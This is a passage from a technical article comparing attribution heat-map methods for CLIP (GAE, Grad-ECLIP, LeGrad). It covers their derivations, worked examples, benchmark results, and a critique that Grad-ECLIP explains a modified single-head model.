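The unmodified code computes the heat map from layer 12 alone and multiplies nothing across layers. It takes the class token's row of gradient times attention, clips it, and averages it over the heads. This is the "clipped product" from the three-patch example in the previous section, so users get a one-layer map under the name GAE, which is a method for combining layers.

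InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, has the same defaults for CLIP. According to its documentation, the result is the matrix multiplication of all blocks, though the start layer controls how many are included. Other public versions don't have this setting and loop over every layer.

The effect of the default start value, 11, also depends on the model. The image encoder of the larger ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, so the default image map combines the last 13, and a one-layer map requires a start value of 23. The text encoder still has 12 layers, so the default word scores come from only the last one.

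InterpretDL's version for Vision Transformers that classify images starts at layer 3, counting from 0, so it uses nine of the 12 layers. It also averages the attention weights and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them, whereas GAE multiplies them within each head and then averages. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 1, and another gives it a weight of 0 with a gradient of −1. GAE averages 0.8 and 0 to get 0.4. InterpretDL multiplies an average weight of 0.4 by an average gradient of 0, so the patch gets 0 because of a head that gave it a weight of 0.

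Some evidence supports relying on the last layer. In their paper on Transformer Attribution, Chefer and colleagues compared the full product with a version that used only the block closest to the output, on a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos. When they blanked out pixels from the highest score to the lowest, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 for the full product and 18.0 for the last block alone (lower is better). In the reverse order, where higher is better, the areas were 54.2 and 52.4. They concluded that most of the advantage over older methods came from combining relevance with gradients, and that multiplying across layers added a moderate amount.

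But a map from the last layer cannot solve the problem GAE was designed for, because it assigns credit to positions in layer 12 regardless of what content they have gathered by then. Likewise, a high score for the word "frisbee" may partly reflect "playing", which the "frisbee" token could draw on in earlier layers.

Starting at a lower layer of the text encoder introduces a different bias. Because the mask hides later tokens, relevance can move only towards the beginning of the caption. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards the first tokens in models with such a mask, and they recommend normalising by the number of tokens each position can attend to. The GAE code for CLIP does not include this correction.

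### The original tests

Chefer and colleagues mention CLIP in the introduction to their GAE paper, but they tested the method only on four other models. VisualBERT and LXMERT both answer questions about images. VisualBERT puts image and text tokens into one sequence, while LXMERT processes them in separate streams that attend to each other. DETR finds objects in photos, and ViT-Base classifies whole images.

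The tests on the two question-answering models used 10,000 questions from a standard dataset and removed tokens in order of their scores. The test on ViT-Base removed pixels from the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for the tests on images. For ViT-Base, the explanations are for the class that the model predicted.

| Model | Removed first | GAE | Transformer Attribution | Rollout |
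|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | highest scores (lower is better) | 51.1 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| LXMERT | lowest scores (higher is better) | 63.2 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| VisualBERT | highest scores | 49.9 | 49.4 | 58.4 |
| VisualBERT | lowest scores | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| ViT-Base | highest scores | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| ViT-Base | lowest scores | 54.6 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

GAE is clearly ahead on LXMERT, where the rules for attention between modalities matter. On the two models with only self-attention, GAE and Transformer Attribution differ by about half a point at most, and each scores higher on one of the two tests. Chefer and colleagues take this as a sign that relevance propagation is unnecessary, which seems right, at least for images. On VisualBERT's text tokens, GAE is ahead by two to three points.

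GAE's largest gain was on DETR. Chefer and colleagues turned the heat maps into object outlines for 5,000 photos. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable scores, they lowered the required overlap with the true outline from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects.

ViT-Base is the closest of the four to CLIP's image encoder because it has the same architecture. However, it was trained on category labels, and the output being explained is the score for one class rather than a cosine similarity with a text vector. These results are therefore weak evidence of how CLIP distributes its attention.

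### Sparse attention and bright backgrounds

GAE has performed less well on CLIP. In 2022, *gScoreCAM* reported that visualisation methods for Vision Transformers either could not be applied to CLIP's Vision Transformers or performed poorly on them, and turned to CLIP's convolutional models instead. In later comparisons, GAE usually scored below Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad. Two explanations have been proposed.

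Zhao and colleagues found GAE's heat maps for CLIP confusing to read, "possibly" because CLIP's attention is sparse. The softmax often puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. GAE multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, so a patch with a weight close to zero gets a score close to zero, however large its gradient. The map then consists of a few isolated spots. The problem mainly concerns images. In their examples, GAE did highlight important words in the captions.

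Based on where the spots appear, Bousselham and colleagues attribute them to the high-attention background tokens described in the previous section. These tokens affect any method that builds its map from attention weights. In one of their examples, with the prompt "Basket", GAE brightens the basket only slightly and produces a lot of noise elsewhere.

Both accounts can be true of the same map, because a sparse row of attention weights with its peaks in the background fits both. Multiplying layers can also make the background brighter. In the two-layer example, suppose patch 1 shows the dog and patch 2 shows an empty corner of the lawn. In layer 2, the class token draws on the dog token twice as much as on the corner token, but the dog token already drew on the corner token in layer 1, so half the corner's score comes through the dog token. If many patches attend to the same corner, each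 adds part of its own score to the corner's.

A bright corner isn't necessarily an error, though. If the token there has received information about the dog and the class token attends to it, the map correctly shows where the class token attended in layer 12. It would still mislead someone who took it to mean that the pixels in the corner matter, since blanking them out might change the similarity score very little.

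Multiplication by attention cannot be the whole explanation either. When Bousselham and colleagues tested SigLIP, a related model with an attentional pooler, every method they tried, including LeGrad, which uses only the gradient, highlighted background regions that stayed the same whatever the prompt. To remove these regions, they made an extra map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set every location above 0.8 in that map to zero in the others. This needs no labels, but it would also erase an object in one of those regions.

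### Weighting the residual connection

GAE always gives the residual connection a weight of 1, however much the attention step changes a token. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, let the weight vary by layer:

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + \beta \bar{A} R, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

To find $\alpha$, Huang and colleagues multiply each number in the token vectors entering the attention step by its gradient and keep the positive products. They do the same for the vectors that come out of attention, before the residual connection adds the incoming vectors back. $\alpha$ is the incoming vectors' share of the total, averaged over all tokens and all their entries. They call these numbers "token values", which are unrelated to the value vectors $v_i$. If attention contributes little to a layer's output, $\beta$ is small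 and the table barely changes in that layer.

They also rescale each row of $\bar{A}$ to add up to 1. This turns its entries back into proportions, as in rollout, and so removes GAE's dependence on the scale of the score. But it also makes a row of tiny contributions look the same as a row of large ones, leaving only the single number $\beta$ to distinguish the layers.

Huang and colleagues tested the variant on CLIPmapper, a model they built by feeding the output of CLIP's frozen encoders to a small trained transformer that answers questions or writes captions. On 10,000 held-out questions, the adaptive weights ranked text tokens better than fixed weights of one half each. The variant also beat rollout on image tokens and GAE on text tokens, but Huang and colleagues report no advantage over GAE on images, where GAE's maps of CLIP have looked worst.

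The explained output was also an answer to a question rather than the matching score $S$. CLIPmapper's added layers take as input the patch tokens that CLIP's image encoder outputs, so those tokens receive gradients, whereas $S$ gives them none. This work does not test whether the weighting improves maps of the matching score.

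## Grad-ECLIP: adding up layer contributions

In Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues treat the image vector as a sum with one term from each layer, divide each term among the patches, and add up each patch's shares. They first presented the method in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024), and their longer 2025 paper gives a more detailed derivation. The class token's final vector really is a sum, so this is a more natural starting point than GAE's product. Turning the sum into a heat map still takes several approximations, and the published method also changes the model it is meant to explain.

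### From the score to the patches

Let $m^{\ell}$ be the vector that the MLP of layer $\ell$ adds to the class token. Following the residual connections from layer 12 back to the input gives

$$x_{cls}^{12} = x_{cls}^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \left( W_O\, o_{cls}^{\ell} + m^{\ell} \right)$$

This is exact, but Zhao and colleagues then leave out the feed-forward blocks. In their equations, the class token after a layer equals the class token before it plus the attention output, so the sum omits 12 of the 24 added vectors.

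Omitting the MLPs matters less than you would expect from that count. They process each token separately, so they can only transform information that attention has already brought in. They also still affect the map indirectly, because the backward pass runs through them to reach the attention outputs.

The next approximation concerns the last step of the encoder, the layer normalisation and the matrix that together turn $x_{cls}^{12}$ into the image vector. Call this step $P$. Zhao and colleagues assume that $P$ is linear, so that projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting its parts and adding them:

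$$F_I = P(x_{cls}^{12}) \approx P(x_{cls}^{0}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} P(W_O\, o_{cls}^{\ell})$$

Unlike the matrix, the normalisation isn't linear, because it divides by the spread of the whole vector, which depends on all the terms. Normalising each term separately would make a tiny term and a huge one come out the same size. The equation therefore makes sense only if $P$ divides every term by the spread of the complete vector.

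With both vectors scaled to length 1, the score is their dot product, and it splits the same way:

$$S \approx S^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} S^{\ell}, \qquad S^{\ell} = F_T \cdot P(W_O\, o_{cls}^{\ell})$$

$S^{0}$ comes from the starting vector, which is the same for every photo, so no patch gets credit for it. Each remaining $S^{\ell}$ depends on the 768 numbers, or channels, in one attention output. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum of those numbers:

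$$S^{\ell} \approx \sum_c w_c\, o_{cls}^{\ell}[c], \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}^{\ell}[c]}$$

Grad-ECLIP sets the weights $w$ to the gradient of the function that the weighted sum replaces, so that both have the same gradient. This matches the function's slope but not its value, so the products need not add up to $S^{\ell}$.

Any method that uses the gradient at a single point has this weakness. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that gradient methods have large errors because they are linear approximations of complex nonlinear processes. Integrated gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) contrasts this with methods such as GAE, which use only the gradient at the end of the path. Grad-ECLIP also uses only that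 gradient.

The weights also substitute gradients of the whole score $S$ for gradients of the layer's own part $S^{\ell}$. The two agree in layer 12 if the linear approximations hold. They differ in lower layers, because the attention output there also changes the class token's queries in later layers, and so changes which patches it attends to. Suppose a patch of grass in layer 5 makes the class token attend more to the dog in layer 9, which raises the score. The layer 5 map attributes the rise to the grass, and the layer 9 map attributes the same rise to the dog.

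The last step is only a rearrangement. The attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so within one layer

$$\sum_c w_c\, o_{cls}[c] = \sum_i A_{cls,i} \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}$$

where $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of the value vector of token $i$. Each patch now has its own share. Zhao and colleagues write $\lambda_i$ for the attention weight and clip negative shares to zero:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic} \Big)$$

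If $\lambda_i$ is the ordinary attention weight, this is the clipped product of gradient and attention from the three-patch example. The method computes $H_i$ in each layer and adds the results.

With addition, multiplying the score by 100 multiplies every layer's map by 100 and leaves the pattern unchanged, which solves one of GAE's problems. But the sum contains no paths through other patches, so patch 2 in the two-layer example gets 0.1 instead of GAE's 0.2. Clipping within each layer also prevents evidence against the caption in one layer from offsetting evidence for it in another.

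In practice, Grad-ECLIP often sums over far fewer layers than its derivation does. After testing different numbers of layers, Zhao and colleagues chose the last layer alone for images and the last eight for text. A standard image map therefore involves no sum across layers, and it is quick to compute because the backward pass can stop in layer 12. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, an image map took 0.0165 seconds, compared with 0.0228 seconds for GAE.

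### Why the method uses value vectors

Several other methods for CLIP don't use the gradient. They take each patch's own vector, pass it through the final projection as if it were the class token, and colour the patch by its similarity to the text. Zhao and colleagues object that CLIP did not necessarily use the highlighted features to compute its score.

There is now strong evidence that such maps can be inverted, with the background scoring higher than the object. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the procedure to dozens of models, using a large set of photos with outlined objects. For models whose final patch tokens go untrained, they used the second-to-last layer. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the patches on the object had a higher average similarity to the object's name than the background patches did in only 2.0% of the images, compared with 98.4%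 for an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier. Schaffer and colleagues don't regard the inversion as a defect that needs fixing, because nothing in CLIP's training requires a patch vector to resemble the text.

Grad-ECLIP avoids the comparison by estimating how the score would change if more of a patch's value vector flowed into the class token. This estimate is meaningful even if the vector is very different from the text embedding.

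### The loosened attention weight

With ordinary attention as $\lambda_i$, the maps suffer from the same sparse softmax that Zhao and colleagues suspect of spoiling GAE's maps of CLIP. They therefore replaced it with the raw query-key similarities, shifted and stretched to run from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = q_{cls} \cdot k_i$$

In the three-patch example, the loosened weights are 1, 0.36 and 0:

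| Patch | Gradient · value | Softmax attention | Score with softmax | Loosened weight | Score with loosened weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax exponentiates the similarities, so undoing it amounts to taking logarithms. The loosened weight is the logarithm of the attention weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which compresses large differences between attention weights. In the earlier example, a background patch had attention 0.5 and gradient 0.02, and a dog patch had attention 0.005 and gradient 1. Multiplying attention by gradient made the background twice as bright as the dog. If the highest attention weight in the photo is 0.5 and the lowest is 0.00001, the loosened weights are 1 for the background and 0.57 for the dog. Multiplying these by the gradients gives scores of 0.02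 and 0.57, which makes the dog almost 30 times as bright as the background.

But the rescaling has two side effects. First, the patch with the lowest similarity always gets a weight of zero, so patch 3 would be missing from the map even if it had a gradient of +10. Second, a head that hardly distinguishes between the patches can get almost the same loosened weights as one with a clear preference. For example, attention weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 become loosened weights of 1, 0.34 and 0, almost the same as for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

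According to Cui and Fan, the released code differs from the formula by scaling the query and every key to length 1 before taking the dot products, so the similarities become cosines. Scaling the query has no effect, because the 0-to-1 rescaling removes any common factor, but scaling the keys removes the extra attention that a long key gets over a short one pointing the same way. Cui and Fan give the example of a query $(1, 0)$ with keys $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the softmax gives the second key more weight. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.707, so the code gives the first key a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The loosened weight can therefore reverse the order of two patches as well as flatten the differences between them.

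### Whether the weight improves the maps

Zhao and colleagues compared the full method with two variants. When they put the softmax back, the map became equivalent to raw attention. If one patch has almost all the weight, it dominates the product whatever the gradients are, so the caption has little effect on the map. They showed this only in pictures.

They did score a variant with no weight, in which every $\lambda_i$ equals 1. They removed pixels from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in order of importance, and separately inserted them in the same order, recording CLIP's classification accuracy over 100 steps of 0.5% of the pixels each. IMD is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion, and higher is better. With the true class as the caption, the top-1 IMD was 0.137 with the loosened weight and 0.118 without it, compared with 0.025 for GAE and 0.070 for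 the best competing method. Most of Grad-ECLIP's lead on ImageNet therefore comes from the gradient and the value vectors.

The weight made more difference with long captions. When Zhao and colleagues altered photos from MS COCO and used the captions to search for them, the top-1 IMD was 0.033 with the weight and 0.001 without it. The weight also concentrated the maps on the named object. On ImageNet photos with outlined objects, it raised the share of the heat map's total value inside the outline from 44% to 60%. In the pictures, the unweighted maps have more noise in the background and near the edges of objects.

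Cui and Fan's figures point the other way for images. They ran deletion and insertion on 1,000 ImageNet photos to check a different claim, and their results include Grad-ECLIP with and without the weight:

| Top-1 accuracy | With the weight | Without the weight |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 deletion step (lower is better) | 51.6% | 49.1% |
| After 5 deletion steps | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| After 5 insertion steps (higher is better) | 39.7% | 45.7% |
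| After 10 insertion steps | 60.4% | 61.9% |

The version without the weight did better at all ten steps in both tests. Insertion minus deletion averaged about 0.16 with the weight and 0.21 without it. Cui and Fan used much coarser steps, at 10% of the pixels each, and replaced deleted pixels with random values. Zhao and colleagues used 50 times as many photos, but the weight's benefit isn't secure if changing the step size or the filling reverses it. For text, the two groups agree that the weight helps. After Cui and Fan deleted five tokens from each caption, the average score fell from 30.7 to 21.1 with the weight and to 22.0 without it.

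### One head instead of twelve

To make a map, Zhao and colleagues run the explained layer with one attention head instead of 12, which is their largest departure from CLIP. This merged head takes the dot product over all 768 channels, applies a single softmax, and uses the resulting weights for the whole value vector.

The merger changes the attention in two ways. It averages the preferences of the heads, so a patch that matters to only one head can lose out. It also makes the softmax sharper. With $h$ numbering the heads, the similarity that enters the single softmax is

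$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \sum_{h=1}^{12} q_{cls}^{h} \cdot k_i^{h} = \sqrt{12} \times \frac{1}{12} \sum_{h=1}^{12} \frac{q_{cls}^{h} \cdot k_i^{h}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

This is the heads' average similarity multiplied by about 3.5. If all 12 heads gave three patches the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the merged head would give them 0.986, 0.013 and 0.001. CLIP's unmodified attention is already sparse, but merging the heads may cause some of the sparsity that the loosened weight is meant to relieve.

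Cui and Fan made this change the centre of their 2026 critique. They argue that every Grad-ECLIP map of CLIP is really a map of a modified CLIP, and that the modified model hardly works. They measured how often it picked the right category for the 10,000 photos of ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| Layers with a single head | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
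| None (original CLIP) | 55.90% | 83.39% |
| Last layer of the image encoder | 2.22% | 5.23% |
| Last layer of the text encoder | 51.93% | 80.50% |
| Last eight layers of the text encoder | 31.29% | 57.38% |

They don't state which version of CLIP they used. The second and fourth rows are Grad-ECLIP's default settings for images and text, respectively. Random guessing would get 0.1% right, so the altered image encoder has kept very little of its ability to classify.

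Individual scores also change. In one example, Cui and Fan paired each of two images with each of two captions and scored the pairs by cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The original model gave the matching pairs 29.1 and 35.1 and the mismatched pairs 16.3 and 14.1. The modified model gave both matching pairs about 17.5 and one mismatched pair 22.5, so it scored the wrong caption higher for one of the two images.

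### The two principles

Cui and Fan derive two principles from these results. An explanation should be faithful to the original model, and it should align with the model's performance.

To support the principle of faithfulness, Cui and Fan compare Grad-ECLIP with methods that deliberately explain a complicated model through a simpler substitute. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complicated one's predictions. These methods train the substitute to behave much like the original, while Grad-ECLIP reuses CLIP's parameters in a different structure without retraining. Even a well-matched substitute may produce the same outputs in a different way, so Cui and Fan would rather leave the structure unchanged. If it must change, they want proof that the two models are sufficiently similar. An image encoder that falls from 56% to 2% does not meet that requirement.

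They also argue that the same heat map would be the natural explanation of the modified model, so two models with different structures and very different performance would share one explanation, which they call absurd. This goes too far, because a heat map reduces a model's behaviour on one image to 196 numbers, and two models can rank the patches alike while producing very different scores.

The principle of alignment is harder to accept. Cui and Fan point out that the modified model gives the image and caption a low similarity score, yet its heat map looks surprisingly good. These results are compatible because a map shows how the patches compare with one another, not how high the score is. The score for a photo of a dog can be too low even if the patches that raise it are on the dog. "Good" here means that the map covers the object, which is a judgement of plausibility.

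Cui and Fan's explanation of why the maps look good is more useful. Loosening the attention reduces its contribution to the product, so the gradient dominates, and the gradient indicates where attention should increase. They think the map therefore presents where the model should attend as where it did attend.

To illustrate this, they took the single-head model, froze everything except the attention map of the last image layer, and repeatedly adjusted that map to raise the score. As the score rose, the product of gradient and attention changed and came to match the model's improved performance. The loosened weight stayed the same throughout, because it comes from the queries and keys. The experiment confirms that the loosened weight can't respond to changes in the actual attention, but it is weaker evidence for the product. Raising the score this way moves attention towards patches with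 high gradients, so the product is almost bound to improve.

### Grad-ECLIP without feature vectors

Cui and Fan use the name Attention-ECLIP for the version of Grad-ECLIP that they rebuilt from attention gradients:

$$H_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{cls,i}}\, \lambda_i$$

This version keeps the single head and the loosened weight but no longer requires the sum over channels. In their tests, the two versions' accuracy on images differed by at most about 0.6 percentage points, and their average scores on captions agreed to three decimal places. Cui and Fan reject both versions for the same reasons.

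In the rewritten formula, Grad-ECLIP multiplies the attention gradient by a flattened substitute for the attention, whereas GAE multiplies it by the attention itself. Within one layer, the two methods otherwise differ only in how they treat heads and at what point they clip, although Zhao and colleagues present Grad-ECLIP as a departure from approaches based on attention maps.

### What supports the single head

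Zhao and colleagues disclosed the change more than a year before the critique. The version of their longer paper that they posted in February 2025 describes the single head and compares it with the original layer. They don't appear to have published a reply to Cui and Fan.

The comparison consists of pictures for the words "dog" and "car". With 12 heads, the map highlighted the named object and some of its surroundings. Maps for the separate heads highlighted different regions, including some outside the object. Zhao and colleagues infer that different heads preserve different information and that their separate softmaxes help the model encode context. They prefer the single head because it selects the most important information and shows the model's attention to the specific target.

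This defence is weak. If the 12 heads bring in context, CLIP used that context in its score, and a faithful map should show it. Removing the surroundings makes the map tidier and easier to believe, but it may also hide the lawn that helped CLIP recognise a frisbee photo.

The deletion and insertion results are a better defence, provided the tests ran on the original model. Zhao and colleagues write only that they fed the altered images "into CLIP", but they must have used the original model, because accuracy averaged 38.4% during insertion and the modified model gets only about 2% of complete photos right. Cui and Fan's test must also have used the original model, because its accuracy started at 71%. In both cases, the modified model produced the maps.

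Grad-ECLIP's ranking of pixels therefore carries information about the real CLIP. When pixels were deleted in the order Grad-ECLIP ranked them, CLIP's accuracy averaged 24.6%, against 33.6% for GAE, which computes its map on the unaltered model. When pixels were inserted, the figures were 38.4% and 36.1%. In an outside test, *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) masked random sets of patches and words in 1,000 image-caption pairs and measured CLIP's score each time. It then predicted the order of these scores by adding up the importance of the patches and words left visible. For the older methods it compared, including Grad-ECLIP, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was moderate, at about 0.5.

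These tests can justify using the map as a rough ranking, but they can't make the derivation valid, because it explains the score of a model that nobody uses. They also don't show that merging the heads helped, because neither group reports scores for the same method with 12 heads.

The comparison would be easy for images. Only layer 12 changes, so the tokens entering it, and their queries, keys and value vectors, are the same in both models. The loosened weight is also the same because it doesn't pass through the softmax. In the formula for $H_i$, only the 768 channel weights $w_c$ differ, because the backward pass starts from a different image vector. Taking those weights from the original model would give a map of the real score without extra computation. For text, using a single head in eight successive layers changes the tokens that each later layer receives, so the value vectors and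 the loosened weights change too.

Cui and Fan disclose that reviewers of their own attention-based methods kept asking for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP, and that they believe its standing harmed the reception of their work. They acknowledge that readers might suspect them of targeting Grad-ECLIP, and they say they don't deny its contributions. They have an interest in the outcome, but the accuracy test is standard and others can repeat it. Their broader preference for methods like GAE is more open to question, because *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* criticises GAE as well.

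### ResNet CLIP, BLIP and ALBEF

Grad-ECLIP needs a final attention step that combines information from many positions into one vector. The convolutional versions of CLIP also have such a step. Their image encoder is a ResNet, which produces a grid of feature vectors, and an attention pooling step combines the grid into the image vector. Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula there, using the value vectors of the grid positions instead of those of the patches. For a ResNet-50 model, their maps highlighted much the same objects as Grad-CAM's, with less background noise.

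The derivation fits this design better than it fits the transformer. In OpenAI's code, the pooling step has no residual connection and no MLP after it, and only a linear map separates the attention output from the image vector, so the derivation doesn't need the sum over layers or the assumption about the final projection. The cosine's normalisation, the loosened weight and the single head remain, and so does the problem of mixed content, because each grid position already combines information from a wide area of the photo.

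Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on a Vision Transformer classifier, where the score for a category replaces the matching score, and on BLIP, another model trained on images and text. The classifier's maps marked the object but had some noise in the background. CLIP and BLIP gave different maps for the same inputs. BLIP's map emphasised the fins in a photo of a tench, a freshwater fish, while CLIP's emphasised the body. For the caption about the dog and the frisbee, BLIP's map emphasised the dog more and CLIP's the frisbee. Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to the models using different features. They report no deletion or insertion scores for BLIP, so some of the difference could come from how well the method suits each model.

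Grad-ECLIP does not cover ALBEF, a third image-text model, which adds attention layers after the two encoders to combine the image with the text. Grad-ECLIP assumes that the last attention output has a linear relationship with the final image vector, but in ALBEF the added layers come between them. In those layers, text tokens can also attend to individual patches, so the image's influence no longer passes through a single class token. GAE has rules for attention between image and text tokens, but Zhao and colleagues leave an equivalent extension of Grad-ECLIP to future work.

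## LeGrad: scoring each layer separately

GAE and Grad-ECLIP differentiate the final matching score $S$ at every layer they use. The gradient at an early layer therefore includes the effects of later layers, so both methods can count the same influence twice. LeGrad instead treats each layer as if the encoder ended there. It compares the layer's output tokens with the caption to get a provisional score $s^{\ell}$, then differentiates that score with respect to the same layer's attention map.

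In layer 5, for example, LeGrad finds which tokens the attention step should draw on more to make that layer's output match the caption better. The calculation doesn't include what layers 6 to 12 do with that output.

### The algorithm

For the image encoder of ViT-B/16, the method runs as follows.

1. Pass the image through the encoder and keep each layer's attention maps and its 197 output tokens, $Z^{\ell}$.
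2. Reduce $Z^{\ell}$ to a single vector, project it to the 512 numbers of a text vector, and compare it with the caption. The result is $s^{\ell}$.
3. Compute the gradient of $s^{\ell}$ at every entry of $A^{\ell}$, set negative values to zero, and average over the heads and over the rows of the attention map:

$$E_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{h\,(n+1)} \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{i} \left( \frac{\partial s^{\ell}}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell}} \right)^{+}$$

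4. Drop the value for the class token, which leaves one number per patch.
5. Average these numbers over the layers, arrange them in a 14 × 14 grid, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

Here $h$ is the number of heads and $n$ is the number of patches. Each backward pass crosses only one layer, so 12 of them take about as much compute as one pass through the whole encoder.

Step 2 doesn't specify whether $f$ uses only the class token or averages all 197 tokens. The supplement to the 2025 conference version by Bousselham and colleagues defines the score only as $s^{\ell} = f(Z^{\ell})$. After the attention step of layer $\ell$, no more information moves between tokens before the score is computed. If $f$ uses only the class token, only that token's row of the attention map has a nonzero gradient, and averaging over the rows just divides it by 197. If $f$ averages the tokens, all 197 rows contribute,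 and the map also reflects how the patches attend to one another.

The average over rows supports the second reading, because it would be redundant under the first. However, the description of a single layer starts from the model's ordinary output, which in CLIP comes from the class token. With averaged tokens, even $s^{12}$ would differ from $S$, because $S$ ignores the final patch tokens. To find out which score a LeGrad map explains, readers can check the code that produced it.

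### Leaving out the attention weight

In the three-patch example, LeGrad clips the gradients of 0.5, 2 and −0.5 to 0.5, 2 and 0, which become 0.25, 1 and 0 after rescaling.

If $f$ is computed from the class token, the identity Cui and Fan proved makes LeGrad's map for layer 12 very close to Grad-ECLIP's without the loosened weight. The remaining differences are that LeGrad keeps CLIP's 12 heads and clips within each one. Keeping the heads is a clear advantage because LeGrad doesn't have to alter the model.

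Even if a background token receives half of the class token's attention, that attention doesn't make it brighter on the map, because only its value vector counts. The token will be dark only if its value vector also has little effect on the similarity score. Bousselham and colleagues report that gradients do stay negligible at "register" tokens, which they describe as keeping the model's internal representations consistent. Their theoretical explanation amounts to saying that such tokens don't directly affect the decision, which is what it needs to show.

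The attention formula does not guarantee a small gradient. *Register and CLS tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* describes patch tokens in another vision model, DINOv2, that store information about the whole image. If the class token gets information about the dog from such a token, its gradient can be large, and LeGrad will brighten a patch of empty background.

Bousselham and colleagues' measurements support clipping better than the near-zero gradients, which they also use to justify it. Those gradients don't justify clipping, because a value close to zero has almost no effect on the map whether or not the method clips it.

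### What clipping and extra layers add

They removed pixels from ImageNet photos, starting with either the lowest or the highest LeGrad scores, and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

| Clipping | All layers | ViT-L/14, lowest first (higher is better) | ViT-L/14, highest first (lower is better) | ViT-H/14, lowest first | ViT-H/14, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 47.81 | 20.80 | 57.57 | 21.73 |
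| yes | no | 49.32 | 19.95 | 59.55 | 19.50 |
| no | yes | 52.01 | 16.80 | 60.28 | 18.26 |
| yes | yes | 54.48 | 15.23 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

On ViT-L/14, using all layers adds 4.2 points to the first score, clipping adds 1.5, and the two together add 6.7.

It is less clear whether the table supports using provisional scores. The supplement describes the alternative to "all layers" as using only the features from the last layer. This could mean a map made from the last layer alone. In that case, the gain comes from having more layers, and differentiating the final score $S$ in each of them might have worked just as well. It could also mean differentiating $S$ in every layer, which would test LeGrad's central idea directly.

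Averaging over layers doesn't help every method. When Bousselham and colleagues applied it to Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the score rose only from 45.26 to 45.31 in the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. They attribute this to token values having different ranges in different layers, a problem they say LeGrad avoids by using only gradients.

But the scale of the gradients can also differ between layers for a reason unrelated to the photo. If the provisional score normalises the pooled vector, as CLIP's own last step does, the same change in attention output rotates a short vector more than a long one. Layers with short vectors would then have larger gradients and more weight in the average.

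### What a provisional score measures

CLIP's training compared the text only with the final image vector. It didn't require a token from layer 5 to resemble a caption's vector after a projection learned for layer 12, so it isn't obvious what $s^5$ measures.

Bousselham and colleagues call $s^{\ell}$ a "proto-decision". They argue that early layers capture coarse features and later ones capture meaning, so scoring each layer separately shows how the evidence develops. Separate scoring also isolates a layer's contribution before later layers transform it, which they say reduces confounding. They interpret the average over layers as an approximate integral of the changing sensitivity along the network.

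CLIP's residual connections give a stronger reason to score each layer separately, at least if $f$ reads the class token. The final class-token vector is the sum of what all the layers add, and the vector after layer 5 is the sum so far. The score $s^5$ measures how closely this partial sum points towards the caption. Scoring layers separately also avoids a problem in Grad-ECLIP. When grass in layer 5 makes the class token attend more to the dog in layer 9, Grad-ECLIP credits both the grass and the dog. LeGrad's score for layer 5 doesn't depend on layer 9, so LeGrad credits only the dog.

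However, later layers also respond to what is already in the sum. Ignoring normalisation, suppose each vector has two entries and the caption's vector points along the first. In layer 5, patch 1 has the value vector (1, 0) and patch 2 has (0, 1). Suppose a later layer detects the second entry and adds twice its value to the first, as an MLP could do when it turns a texture into evidence for "dog".

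| Score differentiated in layer 5 | Gradient at the attention output | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score $S$ | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Provisional score $s^5$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Patch 2 contributes twice as much to the real score as patch 1, but LeGrad assigns it no relevance in this layer. The later transformation, which Bousselham and colleagues regard as confounding, made patch 2 useful.

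This is probably common in early layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues extracted about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and found that they progress from low-level patterns to high-level semantics. A token that mostly encodes curves and positions may be essential to recognising a dog without yet pointing towards the word "dog". Bousselham and colleagues themselves describe early layers as coarse, which suggests the same thing.

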